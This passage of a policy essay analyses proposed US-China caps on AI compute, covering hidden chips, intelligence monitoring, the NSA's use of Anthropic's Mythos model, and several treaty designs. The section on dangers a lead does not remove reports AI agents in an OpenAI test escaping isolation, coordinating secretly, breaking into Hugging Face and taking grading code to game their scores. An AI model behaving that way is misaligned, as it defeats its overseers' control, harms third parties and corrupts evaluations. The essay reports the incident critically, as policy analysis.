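| 1 to 1 | Equal | China ahead by 3 weeks | China ahead by 5 months |

Small-scale cheating would achieve little. If the cap were two million H100-equivalents, China would have to hide 200,000 above the cap to gain three weeks, or two million above it to gain five months. The intelligence agencies would have to judge whether the United States could find them.

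The table also shows that China would gain about five months by secretly doubling its compute, whatever the ratio. At 7 to 1, the United States would still be well ahead when it discovered the cheating, but under parity it would already be behind. The danger would be greater if the number of agents each side could run was what mattered in a war, because China's number would grow in direct proportion to its hidden chips.

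Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China the technology without a treaty. Export controls are also hard to enforce, and smugglers may already have brought China about a third of its compute. A treaty might at least put inspectors in Chinese data centres. But the United States still has all its own chips if China evades export controls, whereas it may have switched off most of them if China evades a treaty.

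That difference is a strong reason not to accept a low compute cap without inspections, but a weaker reason to refuse one that inspectors could check. Other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, which also suggests that detection isn't enough. American officials would need to be able to add compute quickly after a violation, and the president would have to be willing to let them.

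### McGuire's case for a wider lead

McGuire, who was also the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration, wants to change Beijing's incentives before negotiating. He sees three ways to do it. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to make both countries willing to negotiate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for the United States and the Soviet Union. Or it could tighten controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24.

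He chooses the last option, arguing that a Chinese government that saw itself falling further behind, and feared what American AI could do to it, would welcome negotiations that imposed "even modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". It would also keep its promises, because it would expect superior American models to detect cheating and help punish it.

Under the agreement McGuire has in mind, China would accept serious limits and the United States modest ones. The American lead would have to survive, because he relies on it to enforce the terms, so the agreement would be neither parity nor a step towards it.

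MacCarthy and Schonander replied in a July 2026 article for the Brookings Institution that the two governments should not bargain at all. They want technical experts to exchange information on a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on ways to test AI models for them. Each country would then act for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent because neither government made its policy depend on the other's.

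Countries don't need leverage if they aren't bargaining. Cooperating without bargaining is a sensible way to share safety tests, which take few resources and help whoever uses them. It would not produce a compute cap, because no country would switch off most of its chips without knowing what its rival would do. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want a cap, since they reject arms control as a goal of the talks. Their reply therefore weakens the case for a wider lead but doesn't support parity.

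A more damaging objection is that the United States must eventually trade a lead it keeps for bargaining. If it would never give up any of that lead, China gains nothing by negotiating. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib also believes in leverage, but wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal.

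The history McGuire cites also weakens his argument. He notes that Soviet-American nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons throughout that time, so a large lead had not been enough to produce results. The two countries agreed to limit missile launchers only after the Soviet Union had caught up.

Chinese strategists seem to have drawn their own lesson from the Cold War. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military writers say Soviet arms control concessions contributed to the country's decline. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing at which an American brought up nuclear coordination with Moscow and was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." People who think this way might respond to a growing American lead by working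 harder to catch up rather than by signing a deal.

The remaining argument is mainly about timing. The United States would be foolish to give China equal compute first and ask for an agreement afterwards. But that is no reason to refuse parity in an agreement that gives Washington the inspections and limits it wants. McGuire's point about enforcement holds up better. Under parity, American officials could not count on better AI to catch and deter cheating, and would need some other way to do both.

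### What allies would think

The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Their governments accept the risks of these alliances partly because they expect American forces to be better than China's. If they stopped expecting that, they might seek their own arrangements with Beijing, consider building nuclear weapons, or keep American aircraft out of their bases during a war.

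The last possibility would be the most immediate problem. In the Brookings discussion, Culver judges that the United States probably couldn't defend Taiwan without full access to Japanese airfields and ports. All the American facilities in Japan are within range of Chinese missiles, so Tokyo would take a great risk by granting that access. Culver thinks doubts about American commitments could affect Tokyo's decision.

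Nuclear parity caused a similar worry in Europe. In 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that equality between the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces made the Soviet advantage in other weapons more important. Japanese officials could likewise argue that equal compute would make China's advantage in missiles more important. But Schmidt wanted the other imbalances dealt with, and didn't ask Washington to restore its nuclear superiority. Two years later NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about Soviet ones.

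Culver also worries mostly about whether the Americans would come, rather than how good their computers would be. Czin (2026), in *An America adrift risks falling behind China*, already expects that future administrations won't be able to rely on alliances or a favourable balance of military and technological power. These doubts have grown even though the United States has had several times as much compute as China.

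Allies might become more useful under a cap. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. If a cap held both countries to China's present 10%, the rest of the world would have almost as much compute as the two combined. Some of that compute is in countries such as Japan and Britain, which might share it with American forces. Chinese negotiators would probably try to count allied compute toward the American total.

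The argument about allies is therefore the weakest of the five objections to compute parity itself. It is a better reason for consulting Tokyo early and offering it more missile defences or submarines than for refusing a treaty.

### How far could a president overrule the Joint Chiefs?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have no vote on a treaty. By law their chairman is the president's principal military adviser, and the other chiefs can submit their own views if they disagree with him. The president decides whether to negotiate, what to sign and whether to send it to the Senate. He can also replace a chief who objects. Trump dismissed the chairman, General Charles Brown, in February 2025.

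The chiefs have more influence once a treaty reaches the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. The Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties, and the Armed Services Committee often holds its own hearings on those that affect the military. Both can call the chiefs as witnesses. Before their confirmation, senior officers promise the Armed Services Committee to give their personal opinions when asked, even if these differ from the administration's. This promise makes it hard for a president to keep them from answering senators honestly, even though the president can tell them to stop lobbying.

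If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty, and military opposition would make those votes easier to find. But the military's position isn't always decisive. The Senate approved the London Naval Treaty in 1930 despite military opposition, and it rejected Clinton's nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it.

A president could try to avoid the two-thirds rule by using an executive agreement. Nixon submitted the SALT I missile freeze as one, so it needed only simple majorities in both houses. A 1961 law bars the president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments without either a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether chips in a company's data centre count as armaments. Even if they don't, the president would probably need a new law to make Google or Microsoft switch them off, so Congress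 would hold hearings either way.

At those hearings the chiefs would be less familiar with the subject than their predecessors were with missiles. Private companies own most of the chips, and the Commerce Department has more experience controlling them than the chiefs do. The chiefs could explain what American forces would lose under a cap, but senators would have to ask the intelligence agencies whether China could secretly break it.

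## What would the intelligence agencies stand to lose?

The intelligence agencies would have to judge whether China was obeying a compute cap, but they also need compute for their own work. Since its creation in 1952, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has tried to have the most powerful computers available. A cap could hurt the NSA more than the armed forces. But a cap could also get American inspectors into Chinese data centres, which the agencies can otherwise study only from a distance.

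### The NSA's computers

American codebreakers were among the first people to buy computers. The Navy's codebreakers got theirs, ATLAS, in 1950. It had 2,700 vacuum tubes and cost nearly $1 million, according to a declassified NSA history. Another NSA history, *Before Super-Computers*, puts the cost at three times the original estimate. ATLAS's first program was probably for VENONA, the American effort to read Soviet spies' messages from the Second World War.

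The NSA soon had far more material than its staff could sort. In the mid-1950s listening stations were sending it 37 tons of intercepts a month. It spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a machine meant to deal with them, which failed. A study led by former president Herbert Hoover then recommended an attack on Soviet ciphers on the scale of the atomic bomb project, and Eisenhower approved Project LIGHTNING, a research programme for much faster computers.

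IBM proposed a rival machine, HARVEST, at about the same time. Two of the NSA's leading computer experts opposed it because they thought its technology was not advanced enough and that it would take money from their own project. The director overruled them. HARVEST cost more than IBM had projected, ran more slowly and was very hard to use. But it had the first fully automated tape library, the NSA's programmers found new uses for it, and it was in service from 1962 to 1976.

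By 1968 the NSA had more than 100 computers covering five acres, probably the largest collection of advanced machines in the world. It bought its first Cray supercomputer in 1976. The introduction to an internal history, quoted by Fox News, describes the agency as arguably "the largest single user of advanced computing machines in the world".

The NSA's own historians wrote these accounts, and censors removed much of the material on what the computers achieved, so the accounts are better evidence of what the agency wanted than of what it gained. More resources also didn't always produce more intelligence. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998) reports that American codebreaking lost people, sites and money in the 1970s while producing its best information since the Second World War.

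Sheer computing power is also less useful for breaking codes than it sounds. A cipher's key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker must try. Seven times as much compute therefore lets a codebreaker search keys less than three bits longer (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8), and modern ciphers usually have keys of at least 128 bits. Codebreakers look instead for mathematical shortcuts and mistakes. VENONA succeeded because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate copies of keys that were safe only if used once.

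### Where more chips would help

AI can now translate intercepted conversations, probably with fewer chips than one might expect. An hour of talk and its English translation come to about 25,000 tokens. Under the same assumptions as the rough estimate for GenAI.mil, 600 H100s could translate a million hours a day. If AI agents also compared each conversation with years of earlier ones, and this meant reading a hundred times as much text, the work would take about 60,000 chips.

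Some work on satellite images needs even less compute. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the firm later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Those 16 GPUs are equivalent to about five H100s, so no national cap would have stopped the firm from training its model. Searching images of a whole continent takes more compute, but the number of satellites limits how many new images there are to search.

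Searching software for flaws could use almost any number of chips. Governments and companies depend on enormous amounts of code, and an AI agent can always search it again with a different idea. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular well-hidden flaw. A hundred attempts would find it about 10% of the time, and 700 attempts about half the time.

It also matters which country finds a software flaw first. If American and Chinese agents are equally good and search the same program independently, a country with seven times as many agents has a seven in eight chance of finding a given flaw before the other. Under parity, its chance is one in two. The country that finds the flaw first can repair its own systems or break into the other's. It doesn't need aircraft to exploit the flaw, as it would to strike a missile launcher its agents had found.

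This calculation probably exaggerates the advantage. A better model may find flaws that a weaker one would miss however many times it was run. An attacker who already has one way into a network gains less from finding ten more, and a water company may take months to install a repair that an AI agent wrote in minutes. Even so, a compute lead is likely to be more useful for finding and repairing flaws than for most of what armed forces do with AI today.

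### The dispute over Mythos

The NSA has already come close to losing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic announced it in spring 2026, about two months after the company's break with Hegseth. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, had just banned Anthropic's products.

The NSA used Mythos, and in June about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to one version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

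The fullest account is a New York Times article from August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials argued that losing Mythos would make it far harder for them to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. The government was also testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

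By August the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using them to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Pentagon still refused to allow the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

These officials wanted to keep the tool, so they had some reason to stress how much they needed it. They were also arguing about access to one company's model, not about the number of American chips. A compute cap would not necessarily take the best model away from the NSA. But American experts told the Times that China was perhaps six months behind, or less. Once Chinese agencies have a model as good as Mythos, the NSA will have to rely on its own skill and on running more copies for any advantage, and parity would take away the extra copies.

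A president could protect the NSA from most of the cut. Even if the United States had only two million H100-equivalents, reserving 100,000 for the NSA would take only 5% of them. But the president could not stop China from giving its own agencies just as many.

### What "monitoring confidence" meant

During the Cold War, American officials distinguished monitoring from verification. Monitoring was the intelligence agencies' job of finding out what the Soviet Union was doing, while verification was the political decision about whether it had broken a treaty and whether that mattered. Before the Senate voted on a treaty, the agencies estimated how likely they were to detect a violation of each limit, which they called their monitoring confidence. It was high for missile silos, which satellites could photograph, and lower for mobile missiles.

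Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, told senators in 1988 that a treaty was effectively verifiable if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. This standard did not require the agencies to catch everything. Low confidence in detecting violations could be enough for a limit that China, say, would gain little by breaking.

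Some of this monitoring depended on the NSA's computers. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements, known as telemetry. American stations recorded the signals on tape and sent them to the NSA for processing. Analysts then worked out what each sensor was measuring and estimated the missile's performance. From 1969 the NSA used a system called TELLMAN for this, and its replacement often ran around the clock until the end of the Cold War.

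The agencies could also lose their confidence suddenly. In 1979, the Iranian revolution deprived the United States of two stations it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests. Senator John Glenn, a Democrat, voted against SALT II in committee that year because he doubted that the government could still monitor compliance with it.

Intelligence can help with the negotiations too. Before the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Herbert Yardley's codebreakers solved Japan's diplomatic cipher, according to American Heritage. American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for a smaller share of battleships than it was demanding. A compute cap that left the NSA less able to read Chinese communications could make both the bargaining and the monitoring harder.

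### Estimating the compute at Horinger

A data centre full of chips uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat, so outsiders can look for it even though the chips give off no telemetry. Private researchers estimate China's compute from chip sales, power use and satellite images. The agencies presumably do the same with better images, plus intercepts and informants.

Sales records alone leave large gaps. Epoch AI's (2026) estimates of who owns the world's AI chips assign all of Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group, so they don't show where in China the chips are. Trade records sometimes reveal chips that sellers tried to hide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

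Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows how the methods work together. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) starts with the cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but the northern buildings have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to contain many AI servers, which produce a lot of heat. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have much more cooling. From the type, size and number of cooling units, the paper calculates that these four could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

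They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three of the buildings seemed to be operating, with about 170 megawatts of equipment, according to Epoch AI's directory of data centres.

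The chips in a building can't be identified from its roof, so the estimate is based on what Huawei was selling before each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. The estimate also assumes that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported figure for the area. The result is 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

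The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, for one of the largest AI sites in China. A national estimate could be more accurate if the errors at each site were independent, because many would cancel out. If China had 25 sites like Horinger, or about two million H100-equivalents in all, the estimated total would then be accurate to about 13% either way. But if the researchers had made the same mistake at every site, such as assuming that too many racks were full, the national range would be just as wide in proportion, from 0.9 million to 3.5 million.

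Other estimates of Chinese computing also disagree. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count came to more than 24 gigawatts, including centres that do little AI work. The figures also depend on how computing is measured. *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) reports a Chinese figure of 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second), which would be 120 to 230 exaflops by the stricter standard used to rank supercomputers.

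In ChinaTalk, Zakaria hoped that the US government secretly had a credible estimate of its own. If it does, senators would need to know the estimate's error range before approving a cap.

### How much could China hide?

Estimates of smuggling give an idea of how much compute China might hide. Suppose a treaty allows China two million H100-equivalents and the United States either 30 million or two million. For hidden compute, the table uses Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of how much smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

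| Hidden Chinese compute (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites like Horinger | True ratio if the treaty says 15 to 1 | True ratio if the treaty says 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | About 4 | US ahead, 13 to 1 | China ahead, 1.15 to 1 |
| 660,000 | About 8 | US ahead, 11 to 1 | China ahead, 1.33 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | About 20 | US ahead, 8 to 1 | China ahead, 1.8 to 1 |

The largest of these amounts of hidden chips would raise China's chance of finding a given software flaw first from 50% to 64% under parity, but only from 6% to 11% under a fifteen-to-one American lead.

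Today's lead leaves similar room for error. Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's 2026 output already allows for stockpiled and smuggled memory chips. Even if the true figure were twice as high, American officials would have little reason to change their plans.

A low equal cap requires much better monitoring than a high one, because the same number of hidden chips gives a larger relative advantage. If each country could have 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden 660,000 would put China only about 3% ahead.

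The agencies would probably notice eight new sites like Horinger. Builders there began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building started running in June 2025, which left 20 months to spot it by satellite. But China could use existing facilities instead. At Horinger's efficiency, 660,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1.4 gigawatts, or 6% of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues counted. Spread across the roughly 1,000 facilities in their survey, that would be 1.4 megawatts each, which might not require any conspicuous new cooling.

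Chips scattered like this would be of little use for one large training run, but agents looking for software flaws could run on them with almost no slowdown. The agencies may therefore be least confident of detecting the cheating that would most help Chinese hackers.

### What inspectors could learn

Inspections would reduce much of this uncertainty. An inspector at Horinger could count the racks and read the chip labels, replacing a fourfold range with a fairly exact number. Inspectors could also see how well Huawei's chips work in practice, which matters for American export controls and war plans whether or not China is cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as only one of several ways to monitor future AI agreements.

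The United States has gained access of this kind before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. They stayed until 2001. American intelligence had no comparable presence there before the treaty.

Inspections work best at declared sites, and the agencies would still have to find the undeclared ones. Zakaria also points out that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without information about the customers. An inspector who counts every chip in a building still might not know whether the chips are used to write advertisements or to search for flaws in American power grids.

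China would demand the same access to American data centres that the US gets to Chinese ones, and some American centres run classified work. Counterintelligence officers would worry about what Chinese inspectors could learn from the equipment or leave behind. The NSA would almost certainly want its buildings excluded, and China would then ask for the same exclusion for its military sites. The agencies might also hesitate to accuse China of cheating if the evidence would expose an informant or an intercept.

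Intelligence agencies that expected to lose compute under the treaty would have a reason to understate their ability to monitor a cap. But they could also gain from the treaty, because the need to monitor it would give Congress a reason to provide them with more satellites and analysts. Kennedy in 1963 and Clinton in the 1990s both promised better monitoring to win support for their test bans.

### Jay Clayton's task force

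On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force sounds more like a group for domestic AI policy than one preparing an arms control treaty.

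Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in Trump's first term. The Senate held his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job in July. By 19 October, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) already described him as the person directing AI policy.

The choice gives the intelligence agencies more influence over AI policy than they would have had under a task force run by the Commerce Department. Their leaders already talk about AI in terms that suit arms control. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to describe AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to the New York Times article. An official who believes that could want to limit these capabilities or to have more of them than anyone else.

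Clayton's two jobs could also conflict. The director of national intelligence oversees the agencies that would estimate how well the United States could monitor a cap, and is supposed to keep policy preferences out of their estimates. As head of the task force, Clayton might also have to recommend for or against the cap. If so, senators would have good reason to question the agencies' analysts directly.

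## What limits on compute might defence officials accept, and why?

Defence officials who want the US to stay ahead of China can still have reasons to want a limit on compute. AI may pose dangers that a US lead can't prevent. A very large lead might tempt China into sabotage. If the lead is going to shrink anyway, a treaty might preserve some of it. The kind of limit an official would accept depends partly on which of these reasons they believe.

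### A danger that a lead doesn't remove

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

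The American lead in compute did not prevent this, because the agents were American. The Pentagon has particular reason to worry, since it wants agents to help with everything from campaign planning to strikes. It would be embarrassing if an agent broke into the umpire's computer during a war game to improve its score, but the same behaviour on a live targeting network could kill people.

Washington can regulate American AI agents without a treaty, but not Chinese ones. If a Chinese company lost control of thousands of agents, those agents could attack American networks however far ahead the United States was. This is the main reason to want a limit that applies to both countries.

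Competition also makes governments more willing to take risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. It contrasts this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. If a treaty slowed both sides, officials would have less reason to accept the larger risk.

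A cap on chips would not have stopped the July attack. If each of the 1,200 agents needed a tenth of an H100, they could all have run on 120 chips. The United States could switch off more than nine-tenths of its compute and still have enough to run thousands of such attacks. A limit on training might have kept OpenAI from making such capable agents, but only if it had come earlier.

An official who shares Emil Michael's confidence in industry could also reply that OpenAI needed better-isolated tests, which are much easier to arrange than a treaty. Hegseth had already told the department to accept imperfect alignment so that it could move faster. Still, OpenAI is one of the most experienced companies in the field, and it had meant to isolate these agents. The incident is good evidence that companies can't reliably contain their agents, though it gives less support for counting chips as the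 remedy.

### A lead that invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* may carry more weight in the Pentagon than an argument from disarmament campaigners would, because of who wrote it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission that called in 2021 for a two-generation lead in chips. His co-author Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which has worked for the Pentagon. The third author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

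Hendrycks and colleagues consider what China would do if an American project seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The United States might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the AI to find China's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, leaving China unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. China would have reason to disable the project in either case. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

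China could start with espionage. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. If that failed, China could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. It could even fire missiles, though this would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would protect it from some of these attacks, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. American officials thought along the same lines in the early 1960s, when they seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

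A treaty could reduce this danger by limiting the projects most likely to frighten the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, which left both vulnerable to attack. They also want inspections to show which data centres run only ordinary services.

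*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States compete in chips and military AI without trying for a monopoly, but it does not propose equal compute. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could detect it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

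It is hard to know when China would act, though. AI models improve a little at a time, so no single training run clearly stands out as the dangerous one. An early attack would risk war with a nuclear power for very little gain, and a late one might fail. So far China has responded to the American lead by smuggling chips, stockpiling them and copying models. There is no public evidence that it has wrecked any data centres.

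Equal stocks of compute might make sabotage more tempting. If the United States had 15 times as much compute as China, China would have to disable 93% of it to catch up, whereas under parity, disabling a tenth would put China ahead. The fear of sabotage is therefore a better reason to limit and inspect the few largest projects than to make the two countries' totals equal.

### A lead that may not last

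Officials might also accept a limit if they expected China to catch up without one. If the American lead is R to 1, China's stock grows by a factor c each year and the American stock by a factor u, then the two are equal after:

T = ln R / ln(c/u)

Suppose R is 15 and China's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, or doubles about every seven months. The answer depends heavily on American growth:

| Yearly growth of the US stock | Time until the stocks are equal |
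|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years |
| 2-fold | 5.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | Almost 10 years |
| 3.3-fold | Never |

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain accepted parity in capital ships with the United States, which could have outbuilt it. An American official who foresaw electricity shortages at home and rapid growth in China might likewise prefer a guaranteed share of compute to an expensive race.

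Few officials now seem to fear that China will overtake the United States. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China's chipmakers as "probably many years behind", according to Lawder and Chiacu. An official who did have this fear could also tighten export controls, as the Commerce Department did that month. If the Americans could see that China was going to overtake them, the Chinese could see it too and would have less reason to sign an agreement. A ratio is easiest to negotiate while both sides are unsure who would come out ahead.

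### Four designs, starting from 15 to 1

The comparison below assumes that the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents and China has two million. This 15 to 1 ratio is close to the ratio when chips are counted by owner. Counting them by location gives 7 to 1, which makes parity look like a smaller concession. The table also includes a complete draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence.

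| Design | Effect on US compute | What it leaves free | How China would probably see it | Hardest thing to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total stocks, at China's level | Falls by 93% | Algorithms, data and how each side uses its chips | A large gain, at the price of inspections | Hidden chips |
| Ratio frozen at present holdings | No cut, but growth stops or depends on China's | The whole US lead | Permanent inferiority | Hidden chips, though small numbers matter less |
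| Equal ceiling on the largest training run | No cut | Total stocks, inference and experiments | Equal rules, unequal resources | What the chips are doing |
| Civilian cap with a military exemption | Civilian stock falls by up to 93% | All military compute | A loophole that both sides could use | The line between civilian and military |
| MIRI draft | No required cut, but most large-scale training stops | Running existing models | An equal vote, with far fewer chips | Secret research and training |

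Reaching equal stocks through cuts looks worst for the Pentagon, because American owners would have to switch off 28 million of their 30 million H100-equivalents. Negotiators could instead freeze the American stock and let China's grow. If China's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the American lead would shrink from 15:1 to about 4.5:1 after one year and 1.4:1 after two, and the stocks would be equal after about 2.3 years. If the lead started at 7:1, reaching equality would take 1.6 years.

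China could not grow that fast on its own. In the first year it would have to add 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Most of the rest would have to come from American designers such as Nvidia, so Washington could stop the process by stopping the sales. The Pentagon would have time to see whether inspections worked before it lost its lead. Gradual parity would therefore be much less risky than parity by cuts, although American companies would have to stop growing while they helped Chinese companies catch up.

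A frozen ratio of American to Chinese compute would suit the Pentagon best. If both countries kept their present stocks while algorithms improved sixfold a year, the earlier formula would give the United States an 18-month lead in models. China would gain something too, since the American stock would otherwise keep growing. But China would have to accept one-fifteenth of America's compute, and Japan resented being limited to three-fifths of America's battleships enough to leave the naval treaties.

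Many limits are possible between these two designs. At 5 to 1, China could triple its stock of compute and the United States would still lead by about 11 months. At 5 to 3, the old naval ratio, China could have nine times its current compute and the American lead would be about three months. An official who could say how long a lead was enough would have a basis for bargaining.

An equal ceiling on training runs would be the most familiar kind of bargain for the Pentagon, because the same limit would apply to both sides and leave most of the American advantage unrestricted. Both countries could reach a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the Grok 4 run. The United States could still run 15 times as many agents. Its researchers would also have 15 times as much compute for experiments, which in Tadepalli's model would let them improve algorithms about 3.4 times as fast.

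But a ceiling that high would not restrain much. Most Claude models released in 2026 would have fitted easily under it. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a training run at the ceiling would have six times as much effective compute after one year and 36 times as much after two. Negotiators would have to lower the ceiling every year to keep the most capable models from improving.

The United States and China could also agree on a higher ceiling, as Ford and Brezhnev did with missile launchers. If the ceiling were 5 × 10²⁷ operations per training run, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could complete the largest permitted run in two and a half months, while Huawei's site at Horinger would need about three years. Both countries would have the same limit, but the United States would stay ahead in practice until China built larger sites.

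To enforce a training ceiling, inspectors would need to know what chips were doing as well as how many there were. Scher and colleagues point out that chips exchange much more data in training than in inference, so slower connections between them could prevent large training runs. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because a model spends much of that training stage generating answers, which looks like inference.

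### Can a military exemption work?

The Joint Chiefs might accept a civilian cap with a military exemption most readily, because they would keep all their own compute and most of the burden would fall on technology companies. The cap could still affect the military, though, because the Pentagon relies on those companies to train its models. If the cap stopped OpenAI and Google from making better models, the military would have to train its own or use older ones.

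The exemption would also be very hard to police. If the United States declared a tenth of its 30 million H100-equivalents military, the exempt stock would be larger than all the compute in China. China could declare its entire stock military and ignore the cap. Either government could rent exempt chips to a favoured company and call the work defence research. The Commerce Department already argues that it can't reliably separate Chinese civilian and military users, and Chinese officials could say the same about a Pentagon that runs its software in commercial data centres.

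Negotiators could limit the exemption to, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents each. That would be ample for the Pentagon's publicly known uses of AI, but at a third of their rated speed, those chips could also repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three months. Any exemption large enough to be useful could therefore be used to train a leading model, so it would need to ban large-scale training inside exempt sites, and somebody would have to check that the military was obeying the ban.

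The worst effect of exempting military data centres from a compute cap might be on AI development itself. If companies could work without a cap only in those data centres, the most ambitious research would move there. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage secret projects of that kind.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and sit on its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could adjust the limits. The main terms, published in November 2025, are as follows:

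- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Within 120 days, governments must place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
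- Inspectors monitor how these clusters are used. If they can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch those chips off.
- Governments prohibit research into much better training methods and more efficient AI chips.
- As a last resort, a member may sabotage or bomb a project that is trying to build superintelligence, and other members agree not to retaliate.
- A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters.

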